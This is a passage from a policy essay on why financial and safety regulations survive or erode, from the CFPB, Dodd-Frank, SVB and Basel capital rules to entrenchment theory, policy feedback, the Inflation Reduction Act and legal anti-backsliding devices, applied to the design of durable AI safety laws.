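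*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a December 2026 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the Bureau had closed 83% of its open examinations of financial firms and dropped 57% of its enforcement cases. It has since started one new case, compared with 8 to 56 a year historically. It also stopped taking part in joint examinations with the states. Its staff fell by almost 40% between January 2025 and July 2026 through retirements and voluntary departures. The Bureau told the auditors that it wanted to reduce the burden on firms and respect the limits of its authority.

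Courts have mostly prevented larger cuts at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The administration first tried to dismiss up to 90% of the staff, then proposed dismissing about two-thirds. In June 2026 a federal appeals court refused to let the smaller plan take effect immediately (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). A judge then put the layoffs on hold until the Senate confirms a permanent director. The current nominee, Brian Johnson, would not endorse abolishing the Bureau at his July hearing and called it "a creature of statute" (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Director Nominee Brian Johnson Won't Endorse Eliminating the CFPB*, 2026). A Senate committee approved him in a party-line vote in September.

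The statute has therefore preserved the Bureau without ensuring that it does its work. The Bureau's survival fits Lewis's finding that insulated agencies last longer. Its record fits Coffee's cycle less well, because its enforcement seems to depend more on who is president than on how well the public remembers 2008. Coffee wrote in 2018 that the first Trump administration had put the Bureau in "a deep freeze", but it became active again under President Biden.

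To counter the cycle, Coffee proposed a permanent watchdog, funded by fees on banks, whose members would choose their own successors. They would comment publicly on every new rule and perhaps have the power to delay a weak one by up to a year. The Bureau's experience suggests that control over appointments would matter more than funding from fees. Coffee acknowledged that Congress could abolish such a body at any time.

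### What fell and what stood

| Provision | Who weakened it | Did banks have to comply first? | Organised groups with a reason to defend it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on incentive pay | Six agencies, by never finishing the rule | No | Few |
| Swaps push-out | Congress, in a spending bill | Mostly no | Few |
| Mortgage risk retention | The agencies that wrote the rule | No | Few; housing groups opposed it |
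| Volcker rule | Congress and the agencies | Yes | Few |
| $50 billion threshold | Congress, then the Fed | Yes | Few |
| Stress tests | Congress, then the Fed | Yes | Few |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | Its own acting director, and Congress | Yes | Staff union, states, consumer groups |
| Central clearing | Nobody, in its main requirement | Yes | Clearing houses |

The provisions that lost nearly all their force had not yet taken effect, while those that banks were already obeying lost only part of it. This fits the idea that a law becomes harder to weaken once firms have paid to comply with it. But the industry may have fought hardest and earliest against the rules it disliked most, and the sample is too small to separate the two explanations. Either way, a law seems especially vulnerable while an agency still has to write the details.

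The Bureau's staff union and several states also defended it in court, which has slowed its dismantling considerably. Nobody had a comparable stake in the rule on bankers' pay. The rule's supporters, including nonprofits such as Better Markets, which campaigners founded after the crisis, had less money than the banks and no contracts or jobs at risk.

### Silicon Valley Bank as a test

Coffee warned in 2018 that a bank with between $50 billion and $250 billion in assets could still do great damage. His example was Countrywide, which was in that range and was the largest American subprime mortgage lender before the crisis. Silicon Valley Bank was also in that range, with $209 billion at the end of 2022. It failed in March 2023, after customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day. Its chief executive had asked Congress in 2015 to raise the threshold.

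The bank had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its deposits were too large for deposit insurance to cover, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money once they learned of the losses. Michael Barr, then the Fed's head of supervision, published the Fed's own review of the bank's failure in April 2023. He blamed the bank's managers first, but also Fed supervisors, who had missed some of the problems and moved too slowly on the ones they found. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times as many as similar banks.

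Barr's most disputed conclusion concerned the 2018 law and the rules the Fed wrote under it in 2019. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have faced its first Fed stress test before 2024 and stricter requirements for capital and liquidity (cash and assets that a bank can sell quickly). Barr's staff estimated the bank would have fallen about 9% short of the old liquidity requirement in December 2022. Fed staff also told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting.

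Critics, including bank lobbyists, replied that none of this shows the old rules would have saved the bank. A 9% shortfall is small, and the bank could have closed it by rearranging its bonds. No ordinary liquidity rule prepares a bank to lose about a quarter of its deposits in a day. The Fed's main stress scenarios in 2022 and 2023 assumed low or falling interest rates, so they would probably not have revealed the danger that sank the bank. Supervisors had noticed the bank was vulnerable to rising rates and had the power to act. Michelle Bowman, then a Fed governor, objected that the other governors had no part in Barr's review and called for an independent one.

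The old rules would have given supervisors and managers several more chances to find and fix the problem, and the liquidity shortfall would have forced some response, though the critics are probably right that the bank could still have failed. The evidence about pressure on staff is weaker because it comes mainly from interviews, but a change in attitude would be hard to document any other way. Congress was only partly responsible, because it had left the Fed free to keep stricter standards for banks above $100 billion, and the Fed chose to relax many of them.

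### Bank capital after 2023

The failure set off a smaller version of Coffee's cycle. In July 2023 regulators proposed higher capital requirements for banks with as little as $100 billion in assets, partly to carry out international standards agreed in Basel after the 2008 crisis. Banks campaigned against the plan, and in March 2026 the Fed and two other agencies withdrew it and proposed a new one. R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026) welcomed the new plan as a correction. The Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (2026) that it would cut required capital by about 5%, while the earlier plan might have raised it by 20%.

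Bowman, who now holds Barr's old post, told Congress on December 1, 2026 that she expected the Fed to finish the rules that month (Schroeder, 2026, *Bowman*). The board scheduled its vote for December 10 (Gayed, 2026, *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*). The Fed also plans to raise the bank size at which tougher standards apply (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

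This cycle took less than four years, and regulators abandoned the stricter plan before it took effect. Part of the reason may be that the government protected all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those above the insurance limit. As a result, few voters lost money and public anger faded. The change of president in 2025 also mattered because it brought in regulators who wanted lighter rules.

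### Is Europe different?

In 2018 Coffee saw no similar retreat in the European Union. He suggested that Europe's fragmented politics slow both reform and its reversal. One party can take over the US government in a single election, but no party governs the whole EU. A lobbyist who wins over the French president still has to persuade many other governments and the European Parliament. Coffee was unsure of this explanation and thought Europe might instead have been busy with Brexit, or might be at an earlier stage of the same cycle.

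In 2014 the EU capped bankers' bonuses at 100% of salary, or 200% with shareholders' approval. Britain opposed the cap but could not remove it while it was a member. It left the EU in 2020 and abolished the cap in October 2023, while the EU kept it. This supports Coffee's explanation, because British bankers had lobbied against the cap all along, but the British government could make the decision alone only after leaving the EU.

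The EU's bank capital rules are a counterexample. The EU wrote most of the final Basel standards into law in 2024 and applied them from January 2025. But the European Commission postponed the rules on trading risks to 2026 and then to 2027, because American regulators had not adopted their version and European banks feared a disadvantage. The law let the Commission do this on its own authority unless the Parliament or the member states objected, so most of the obstacles that Coffee described did not apply. In June 2025 the Commission also proposed looser rules for securitisation, the bundling of loans into securities, which played a large part in the 2008 crisis. The EU has since also postponed parts of its AI Act.

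Europe also had less to undo in some areas. The Commission proposed in 2014 to ban the largest banks from trading for their own profit but later dropped the idea, so the EU never had a full equivalent of the Volcker rule to weaken. In other areas the EU has continued to expand regulation, and its new authority against money laundering began work in 2025. Coffee's claim holds fairly well for changes that need new legislation, but less well where one institution can postpone a rule or where looser rules abroad put pressure on European firms. His suggestion that Europe was at an earlier stage of the cycle looks stronger now than it did in 2018.

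### Correction or erosion?

Some rollbacks do not reduce safety. Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, argues that legislatures make bad laws in a crisis, and Coffee accepts that haste can produce excessive rules. After the Enron scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to expensive audits of companies' internal controls. The expense was disproportionate for small companies, and Congress and regulators later gave them relief while keeping the requirement for large ones. Coffee also concedes that Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold was probably too low.

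Calomiris argues that Dodd-Frank raised the cost of banking, pushed lending to less regulated firms and still failed to fix the main causes of the crisis. In December 2008, Citigroup reported a healthy capital ratio of 12%, while the market value of its shares was below 2% of its assets. He would replace part of the present system with a rule that makes banks raise new capital when the market value of their shares stays below a set share of their assets, such as 10%.

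His proposal suggests a way to tell correcting a rule from eroding it. Someone correcting a bad rule still wants the protection it was meant to provide and offers a better way to provide it. By this test, letting the pay rule lapse was erosion, because regulators put nothing in its place, while relief for small companies under Sarbanes-Oxley looks like correction.

The timing and direction of changes also help distinguish correction from erosion. Congress repealed most of the swaps push-out before the banks had to comply, so the repeal could not have been a response to experience with the rule. If hasty laws were as often too weak as too strict, some corrections would tighten them, and ten corrections in a row would all loosen them only about one time in a thousand. Coffee found in 2018 that American changes since 2012 had gone almost entirely towards deregulation. This is evidence of erosion,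 but it is not conclusive, because Romano's supporters would say that crisis laws are nearly always too strict.

Some changes are partly a clear correction and partly open to dispute. A threshold fixed in dollars covers more banks as prices rise, which makes the rule stricter. Adjusting the threshold for inflation alone would only keep the rule where it started. The Fed is considering adjusting such thresholds every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). Inflation between 2010 and 2018 would have raised the $50 billion threshold to only about $58 billion, so the rest of the increase to $250 billion needed some other justification.

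Such justifications are hard to judge between crises, because the benefits of loosening appear first. In October 2026 Bowman said that banks were using their expanded balance-sheet capacity to hold more government bonds. *Bowman says eSLR reform has boosted bond market function* (Campbell, 2026) reported this as a success for a recent cut in capital requirements. It may well be one, but the main drawback of lower capital is that a bank has less to absorb losses in a crash, and several good years in a row provide almost no evidence about how much that would matter. Regulators could reduce this bias toward loosening by stating in advance what losses they expect the looser rule to allow and what evidence would make them restore the old one.

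## How lawmakers try to bind their successors

Congress gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau its own source of money to protect it from later Congresses. Lawyers call this entrenchment, which means making a political decision harder to change. Levinson and Sachs (2015) distinguish two kinds in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*. Formal entrenchment uses legal rules to make a law harder to change than an ordinary one, for example by requiring two-thirds of legislators to agree. Functional entrenchment makes a policy hard to reverse by changing who has power or who has a stake in it.

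### Can one legislature bind the next?

Suppose Congress required AI companies to test their most capable models, and barred later Congresses from repealing the law without a two-thirds vote. The two-thirds requirement would not bind a later Congress, which could repeal the whole law by a simple majority. American lawyers have accepted this rule since the early republic, and the Supreme Court stated it in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810): "one legislature cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature."

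In the same case, though, the Court stopped Georgia from taking back land that an earlier legislature had sold. A government's sales and contracts can therefore bind its successors, even though its general laws cannot. How far they bind is unsettled. The Court has enforced some government contracts but refused to enforce others, reasoning that a government cannot sign away its basic powers. Even when a contract is enforceable, the government can usually change its policy if it pays damages.

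The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued for abandoning the traditional rule in *Legislative Entrenchment: A Reappraisal* (2002). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The Constitution contains no such rule. Lawyers took it from Britain, where Parliament is sovereign. Congress is not sovereign in that sense, because it already works within limits that it cannot change by itself.
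2. Legislatures already bind their successors by lawful means. A legislature that wants to keep cyclists out of a park can replace the concrete paths with gravel, and a later one will have to pay for new concrete to bring them back.
3. The power to make binding promises is useful. For example, a government that can commit itself to repaying its debts can borrow more cheaply.
4. An unrepealable law might lock in a mistake or serve a faction, but so might a contract, a public debt or a gravel path, and the law allows all of those.

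They concluded that a legislature should be free to entrench a statute as long as it breaches no other part of the Constitution.

Critics reply that later legislators usually know more than earlier ones. The law professor Julian Eule imagined a Congress that forbids spending on nuclear weapons for ten years, followed by a threat that only nuclear weapons could deter. He also thought elections would lose much of their purpose if a new majority could not change what the old one had done. Stewart Sterk pointed out that a party that had just lost an election could use its last weeks in office to entrench its entire program.

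The comparison with gravel paths also seems weak. A later legislature can replace the gravel by majority vote if it is willing to pay, but money cannot remove a two-thirds requirement. This objection is weaker against mild entrenchment. Most bills already need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes because of the filibuster, so a clause requiring 60% for five years would add little there. But Levinson and Sachs say legal scholars are close to a consensus against formal entrenchment, and nobody drafting an AI law should count on a court to enforce an entrenchment clause.

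### Changing who has power

Lawmakers can often bind their successors without a special voting rule. President Franklin Roosevelt wanted Social Security, the US public pension, to be politically impossible to repeal. Older Americans were not a powerful group before it passed in 1935. The program gave them an income to defend and the means to organise, and politicians have been afraid of cutting it ever since.

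Levinson and Sachs describe several routes to functional entrenchment. One is to strengthen a policy's allies, as Social Security does. Free-trade agreements do this too, because exporters grow richer and lobby for more trade, while firms that compete with imports shrink.

Lawmakers can also weaken their opponents. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republican legislature restricted collective bargaining by most public employees and stopped their unions from collecting dues through payroll deductions. Unions provide money and volunteers mainly to Democrats. Within two years the share of the state's public employees represented by unions fell from 53.4% to 37.6%.

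A policy can even change who the voters are. If a town bans smoking in public places, some smokers will quit and others will move away, so the ban should become more popular. Congress changed the electorate on a larger scale when it admitted Nevada as a state in 1864. Nevada had only about 40,000 people, but it regularly sent Republicans to Congress for the next thirty years.

Finally, lawmakers can move a decision to another body, such as a central bank, a court or an international organisation. This works only if the new arrangement is harder to undo than the policy itself. After losing the election of 1800, the Federalists created new federal judgeships and filled them with supporters who were supposed to serve for life. The next Congress abolished those judgeships in 1802. International agreements can add protection because breaking one is politically damaging, but the EU has still twice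 postponed part of the latest Basel bank standards.

Richard Lazarus, a professor of environmental law, combined several of these ideas in 2009 when he sketched a climate law that could survive hostile governments. He suggested tradable emission permits, whose owners would lose money if Congress repealed the law. He also wanted to tie the law to a treaty and shield the officials in charge from short-term economic pressure. He considered making the law unrepealable but rejected the idea as too extreme and legally doubtful.

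### Laws that become almost constitutional

Some laws become so widely accepted that full repeal is almost unthinkable, even though they have no special legal protection. The legal scholars William Eskridge and John Ferejohn call them superstatutes in *A Republic of Statutes* (2010). Their examples include the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the Endangered Species Act of 1973. In their account, a social movement pushes for a new principle, and legislators debate it at length before passing a law. Agencies then work out how to apply the law at an acceptable cost, avoid disasters and win over more of the public. Eventually even former opponents accept the principle.

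*Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011), a critical essay on the book, argues that this gives too much credit to debate. Legislators mostly bargain, giving up some of their goals to get enough votes. The National Environmental Policy Act, for instance, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects, but courts have read it as not requiring any particular level of protection. Partisan argument over most environmental laws of that era never stopped, and the essay attributes their resilience partly to their moderation and partly to agencies' skill at managing conflict.

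The theory is also hard to use for designing a law, because a superstatute can be recognised only after it has lasted for decades. Even then its protection is incomplete. Eskridge and Ferejohn counted the Voting Rights Act of 1965 as one. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down the Act's formula for deciding which states needed federal approval to change their voting rules, even though Congress had renewed the Act by large majorities in 2006.

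### Why some reforms stick

Policy feedback is the way a policy, once in place, creates supporters or opponents who affect its survival. In his book *Reforms at Risk* (2008), Eric Patashnik, a political scientist at Brown University, studied what happens to reforms after they pass. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Can Democrats design social programs that survive*, he said that reforms last longer when their beneficiaries organise, and when firms or consumers make investments that depend on the policy and are hard to reverse. Dividing a reform's opponents also helps it last. Airline deregulation in the United States made the industry less united, and so less able to lobby for a return to the old system.

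A company gains less from the repeal of a rule once it has invested in complying. Suppose a testing rule costs a company $20 million to set up and $3 million a year to run. Before the company complies, repeal would save it both costs. Afterwards, repeal would save only the $3 million a year, and the company might even want to keep the rule so that new competitors have to spend $20 million too. This could be one reason why the parts of Dodd-Frank that had not yet taken effect did worst.

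Policy feedback is stronger when people can see what they are getting. The main benefits of the Affordable Care Act took three or four years to begin, while some costs were visible early, which Patashnik thinks made the law more vulnerable. Its ban on charging sick people higher premiums was popular and survived. Congress repealed the tax on expensive health plans and the board meant to restrain Medicare spending, although the economists who helped design the law had expected such measures to do the most to control costs.

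Patashnik also said that it is much harder to build a coalition around a health regulation that slightly reduces the spread of disease, even if it does a great deal of good. He and Kent Weaver of Georgetown University expect trouble for any policy that spreads its benefits thinly and imposes large, immediate losses on particular groups. Most AI safety rules fit that description. Popularity in polls may not help these rules much, because Patashnik considers organised groups a better guide to whether a policy lasts than public opinion when it passes.

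### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was close to a deliberate test of policy feedback. It offered clean energy tax incentives worth up to $730 billion over ten years, and Democrats passed it without any Republican votes. According to CSIS's *Can Local Economic Interests Affect Congressional Votes on Climate*, 85% of the investment and 68% of the jobs were due to go to Republican districts. The Act's supporters intended this, reasoning that Republicans would have a reason to protect the law if factories opened in their districts.

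After Republicans won the presidency and both chambers in 2024, Ragusa thought the Inflation Reduction Act had "a good chance of surviving" the next Congress. He cited the location of its benefits, the billions that powerful companies stood to lose, and disagreement among Republicans about subsidising manufacturing. His forecast concerned formal repeal, and he warned that the law was too new to be entrenched. *Who will oppose a repeal of the Inflation Reduction Act's clean energy subsidies* (Mihan and Fankhauser, 2025) named 32 House Republicans who might oppose a full repeal. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter asking for the credits to stay.

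The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, ended the credits for buying electric cars that September. Wind and solar developers could still get credits if they started building within a year or finished by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, grid batteries and carbon capture mostly survived, with new restrictions on projects linked to countries such as China. CSIS called the result essentially a full repeal for wind and solar, while Harvard's summary of a later study described the overall result as a partial repeal.

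The House had first passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, so one more Republican voting no would have defeated it. But those who signed the March letter supported it (The New Republic, *The 21 Republicans Who Flouted Their Voters' Wishes on Clean Energy*). Republicans represented 17 of the 20 districts due to receive the most investment from a credit for manufacturers, and all 17 voted for the bill (The Spokesman-Review). Buddy Carter of Georgia, whose district had seven projects and 4,462 jobs linked to the Act, said he voted for the bill because it would carry out the president's full domestic agenda (Inside Climate News, *House Republicans Have Passed a Bill to Gut the IRA*). Thirteen Republicans voted for the House plan and then urged the Senate to soften it (Axios, *Clean energy's political test looms now that Trump bill is law*, 2025).

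Carter's explanation suggests one reason the strategy failed. Ragusa had argued that repeals are difficult partly because they leave legislators little to trade. Republican leaders avoided this problem by putting the cuts in a bill that also contained large tax cuts and other things their members wanted. A member who wanted to save a local factory had to vote against the whole bill and defy a popular president of his own party.

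Voters also didn't connect the factories with the Act. *Study examines why Biden failed to get credit for IRA* (Waldman, 2026) reports that Alexander Gazmararian and colleagues found people were more likely to credit their governor than President Biden for a green energy project. Half of Republicans thought such projects helped their local economy, so dislike of the projects doesn't explain this. Research for the Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* found that few of the workers who benefited were mobilised to defend the policy. Many of the promised jobs did not exist yet, so there were no workers to lobby for them.

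Ted Nordhaus, in *After the Green Vortex*, sees the vote as the end of the theory that local green investment would win over Republicans. The vote counts against the simple version of that theory, in which money in the right districts is enough. It is weaker evidence against policy feedback in general, because the Act was less than three years old and constituencies take time to form. The credits that survived tended to help industries that had strong lobbies before 2022, such as nuclear utilities and oil companies interested in carbon capture. But if supporters of the theory always ask for ten years before judging it, almost no early failure of a law could count against the theory.

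### Who would defend an AI safety rule?

Coffee called the prevention of financial collapse a "political orphan", and preventing AI catastrophes seems to be one too. Lawmakers who want an AI safety rule to last may therefore have to look for groups that would profit from it.

Companies that test or audit AI models would have a reason to defend a law requiring independent tests, since it would bring them fees. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement for audits of internal controls is a precedent, since Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest firms from it. But auditors have less at stake than the companies they audit. If ten AI developers each paid $5 million a year for audits, the auditors would take in $50 million, of which perhaps $10 million would be profit. Repeal would cost the auditors that $10 million and save the developers $50 million, plus whatever they gained from releasing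 models sooner. Auditors also earn as much from an easy audit as from a demanding one of the same price, so they would probably fight repeal harder than they would fight weaker audit standards.

Insurers would like rules that make accidents rarer and easier to predict, especially if the law required developers to buy insurance. They have less reason to care about the worst accidents. An insurer whose policy pays at most $500 million loses no more in a $50 billion disaster than in a $500 million one. Insurers can also refuse to cover AI.

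An AI company that already tests its models thoroughly has a reason to support a law that makes its rivals do the same. A few such companies would have the advantages of a small group that Olson described, and they could speak with authority about the cost of compliance. But their support might not last. A company that falls behind could decide it needs looser rules, and a large company may prefer paperwork that burdens small competitors to tests that would delay its own products.

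Safety staff at AI companies know the most about the dangers, but their employers would save money if safety rules were repealed. Employees of a public testing agency would be freer to defend the agency, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's union has done. Large customers such as hospitals and banks might be more useful still, because they already have lobbyists, unlike most of the public, and may be liable if the AI systems they buy harm patients or clients. If their purchasing contracts rely on a legal safety standard, repeal would force them to check each system themselves or accept more risk.

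### Should safety laws expire?

Making a rule durable is a mistake if the rule is bad, and legislators often write safety rules when they know least. This is Romano's main concern in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014). She argues that after a financial crash, legislators who want to be re-elected have to act before anyone understands what went wrong, so they turn to ready-made proposals that advocates prepared for other problems. The many stages of the American legislative process then make the law's mistakes hard to correct. For example, Congress took eleven years to make fairly small changes to a 1977 law against bribing foreign officials.

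Romano proposes a sunset clause as a remedy, under which a law expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. She suggests five or six years, by which time people should better understand the crisis and the law's effects. She would also let regulators grant exemptions so that they could compare approaches. Thirty-five American states adopted sunset laws in the 1970s for reviewing their agencies. The reviews led states to close some minor agencies and improve others, but no major agency closed, so a sunset clause doesn't necessarily end what it covers.

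Romano (2024) later found that crises are associated with new financial laws and that these laws have a significantly different regulatory impact from laws passed at other times. This supports her description of how Congress behaves, but it doesn't show that the laws are worse, because a severe crisis might justify more regulation. Her point about ignorance applies to AI even without a crisis, since nobody can know in detail what models will be able to do in five years.

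Coffee objects that the financial industry would capture the reviews, because public attention would have faded by the renewal date. Romano replies that unions, public pension funds and trial lawyers are also permanent, well-funded lobbies, and that businesses often disagree with each other, as large and small companies did over Sarbanes-Oxley. Her reply has some merit for investor protection, but Coffee's objection seems stronger for AI safety, which has fewer established defenders.

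Sunset clauses also change who benefits from inaction, which Romano's reply doesn't alter. Suppose a bill must pass four stages, and a safety law's supporters have a 70% chance of winning each. Opponents of a permanent law must win all four stages to repeal it, so their chance is less than 1% (0.3^4). If the law expires, its supporters must win all four to renew it, so their chance is 24% (0.7^4). The real difference would be smaller because the same people often influence several stages, but renewal would still be much harder than defending a permanent law.

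Sunset clauses do little harm to policies with powerful beneficiaries. President George W. Bush's tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 were due to expire in 2010, but the cuts' designers expected the beneficiaries to demand an extension, according to Levinson and Sachs. Congress extended the cuts and later made most of them permanent. Patashnik recommends short expiry dates only for this kind of policy, such as dental benefits for pensioners. He would make policies with scattered or weak beneficiaries as permanent as possible, and preferably protect them for at least a decade. On his advice, an AI safety law should not have a five-year sunset clause.

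A legislature could instead order a public review after five years and leave the law in force unless it votes to change it. This would produce much of the information Romano wants without putting the whole law at risk. But legislators could ignore the review, which they could not do if the law were about to expire.

Reviews don't fully answer the democratic objection to entrenchment. Levinson and Sachs point out that functional entrenchment can keep an unpopular policy in place as well as an unrepealable law can, and is harder for courts to recognise. But some methods are easier to defend than others. Publishing the results of safety tests may build support for a rule by giving voters evidence, but they remain free to reject it, whereas cutting off an opponent's funding can protect a rule even if most voters would have agreed with the opponent.

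### Fixed duties and adjustable thresholds

Lawmakers can avoid part of the conflict between durability and learning by entrenching a law's procedures while leaving its technical details open to revision. A duty to test dangerous models, publish the results and report accidents could remain useful for decades, but the computing threshold that decides which models it covers probably won't. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after five years a developer could match a model at that threshold with about 3% of the computation. The new model would be just as dangerous, but the law would not cover it.

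The central requirement of the National Environmental Policy Act has lasted for more than fifty years, but it is only procedural. An agency must study a project's environmental harm, but it can then approve the project anyway. An AI law that required only testing could likewise last a long time while companies went on releasing models that had failed their tests.

Adjustable thresholds also give opponents an easy way to dilute a law, as the Fed's looser standards for mid-sized banks showed. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* traces this problem to the blurry line between adapting a law and undermining it. Lawmakers could make that line clearer by stating in the statute what the threshold is for, such as covering every model that could substantially help someone build a biological weapon. The old threshold would then apply until the agency published evidence that a new one still served that purpose.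 Anti-backsliding clauses go further and forbid an agency to weaken a standard at all.

Frequent revisions would also discourage the investments that help protect a rule from repeal. Revising thresholds on a fixed schedule, perhaps every two years, would let companies plan. The agency would still need emergency power to act sooner, because a dangerous new ability could appear between revisions.

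## Legal requirements that slow or block deregulation

Anti-backsliding clauses and several other legal devices make it harder for an agency to weaken a safety rule. Most experience with these devices comes from American environmental and energy law, where presidents of opposite parties have tried for more than forty years to undo each other's rules. None makes a rule permanent, but several have delayed a hostile administration by years.

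### The duty to give reasons

American courts can strike down an agency's decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", including a decision to repeal a rule. In 1977 the Department of Transportation required carmakers to fit airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. The Reagan administration repealed the requirement in 1981, arguing that carmakers would mostly choose automatic belts that passengers could detach, so the rule might save few lives. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court held the repeal unlawful because the department had not explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

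The Court later eased this duty somewhat. Under *FCC v. Fox* (2009), an agency must have good reasons for a new policy but does not have to prove that the new policy is better than the old one. It must explain itself more fully if it contradicts its own earlier findings or if people have relied on the old policy. In 2020 the Court blocked the first Trump administration from ending a program that protected immigrants who had come to the United States as children, partly because officials had not considered how those people had come to rely on it. The money companies have spent complying with a rule can therefore help protect the rule in court as well as in politics.

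Rules with large measured benefits are the hardest to repeal. Suppose an agency's own analysis found that a testing rule prevents $300 million of harm a year and costs companies $100 million. Repealing the rule gives up $200 million a year in net benefits, so the agency must either show that the analysis was wrong or defend the loss. An agency that does this can still win in court. In March 2020 a federal judge upheld the repeal of Obama-era standards for hydraulic fracturing on public lands (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2020).

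### Anti-backsliding clauses

Federal law forbids the Energy Department to weaken an appliance efficiency standard. In January 2001, at the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, the department published a rule requiring new central air conditioners to be 30% more efficient. The Bush administration postponed the rule and then replaced it with a 20% standard. In *NRDC v. Abraham* (2004), a federal appeals court held that this ban had protected the 30% standard since its publication, years before manufacturers had to comply, and the standard took effect in 2006 as scheduled.

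This kind of clause is unusually valuable because it covers the period between a rule's publication and its application date, when most rules are weakest. Its main weakness is that an agency may be able to change what the standard applies to. Congress limited showerheads to 2.5 gallons a minute in 1992 and has not changed that limit, but in 2020 the Energy Department decided that each nozzle of a multi-nozzle shower counted as a separate showerhead, so a three-nozzle shower could use three times as much water. The Biden administration reversed this in 2021, and in 2025 President Trump ordered the department to drop the Biden definition without asking for public comment.

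The department also set out to rescind more than twenty energy and water standards while offering little economic analysis, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Deregulatory Playbook*.

### Deadlines

When a legislature sets a deadline for an agency to issue a rule, opponents of delay have clear grounds to sue if the agency misses it. In 2020 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) conceded that it had violated a duty under the Clean Air Act to regulate coke ovens, which turn coal into a material for making steel. The same year, an appeals court found that EPA had unreasonably delayed action on a pesticide in pet products that threatens children's brain development. Deadlines can also stop an agency from reversing a rule it has already issued. Another court threw out such a reversal by the highway safety agency because the time Congress had allowed for reconsidering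 the rule had run out.

The usual remedy for a missed deadline is a new deadline, so a determined agency can delay for a long time. Two environmental groups are now suing EPA over incinerator standards that they say it has refused to set for 25 years (Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*). An agency can also meet a deadline by issuing a weak rule.

### Citizen suits

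Many American environmental laws let private citizens sue to enforce them, which matters most when the government has stopped bringing its own suits. Under the Clean Air Act, a citizen can sue a polluter for breaking the law or sue EPA for failing to do something the Act requires, usually after 60 days' notice. The coke-oven case was one such suit. In another, brought by Environment Texas and the Sierra Club, a Texas judge fined ExxonMobil $14.25 million in 2021 for pollution from its Baytown complex.

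Legal requirements can fail to block deregulation when nobody can prove a personal injury. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a conservation group challenged a decision that the Endangered Species Act did not cover American projects abroad. Two of its members had seen the animals' habitats and hoped to return some day, but the Supreme Court said this was too vague to give them a right to sue. The same rule would make it hard to sue an AI company for skipping a safety test, because the risk from an untested model falls on everyone and may never materialise, unlike the smoke that a refinery's neighbours breathe. Someone who was refused test results that the law entitled them to see would probably have a better case.

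### Agency independence

Congress has often assigned regulation to commissions whose members serve fixed terms and whom the president can remove only for misconduct or neglect. The Supreme Court approved this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). A new president therefore had to wait for vacancies before changing a commission's policy.

That protection is largely gone. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, and told her only that her "continued service on the FTC is inconsistent with" his administration's priorities (Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026)). On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the limits on removing FTC commissioners are unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (Congressional Research Service's *Trump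 v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026)).

The Federal Reserve is the exception. The Court did not let the president remove Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over alleged false statements on mortgage documents (National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). In an earlier order, it had stressed the Fed's unusual structure and history, and a new AI regulator could hardly claim the same. Fixed terms offer much less protection if the president can end them at any time, so the FTC ruling also makes Lewis's finding that insulated agencies last longer a weaker guide to the future. The agencies he studied all existed while *Humphrey's Executor* was good law.

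### Minimum standards

A federal law can set minimum standards and let states exceed them, so that weaker federal rules don't reduce protection everywhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court narrowed the scope of the Clean Water Act, which left many wetlands without federal protection. The Act lets states set stricter rules, and in 2024 Colorado passed a law to protect such wetlands. But states must be willing to act, and some have laws that forbid their agencies to exceed federal standards.

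Stricter state rules are less secure where states need federal permission to set them. The Clean Air Act generally bars states from setting emission standards for new cars, but EPA can grant California a waiver to set stricter standards, which other states may copy. The first Trump administration withdrew a waiver in 2019, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and Congress cancelled several newer waivers in 2025.

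### How deregulation has fared in court

The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University tracked lawsuits against the first Trump administration's agencies and filed briefs in several of them. It counted 58 successes and 200 failures for the agencies, a success rate of 22% (Brookings' *Examining some of Trump's deregulation efforts*). Earlier studies had found that agencies win about 70% of the time. *Tired of Winning* (Davis Noll, 2021), by the Institute's litigation director, analyses a version of this dataset that leaves out independent agencies and counts rulings by different courts on the same rule separately.

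| First-term cases | Agencies' success rate |
| --- | --- |
| All 278 cases | 23% |
| Rules that reduced regulatory requirements (79 cases) | 16% |
| Rules that delayed earlier rules | 6% |
| Decisions by Republican-appointed judges or majorities (89) | 45% |
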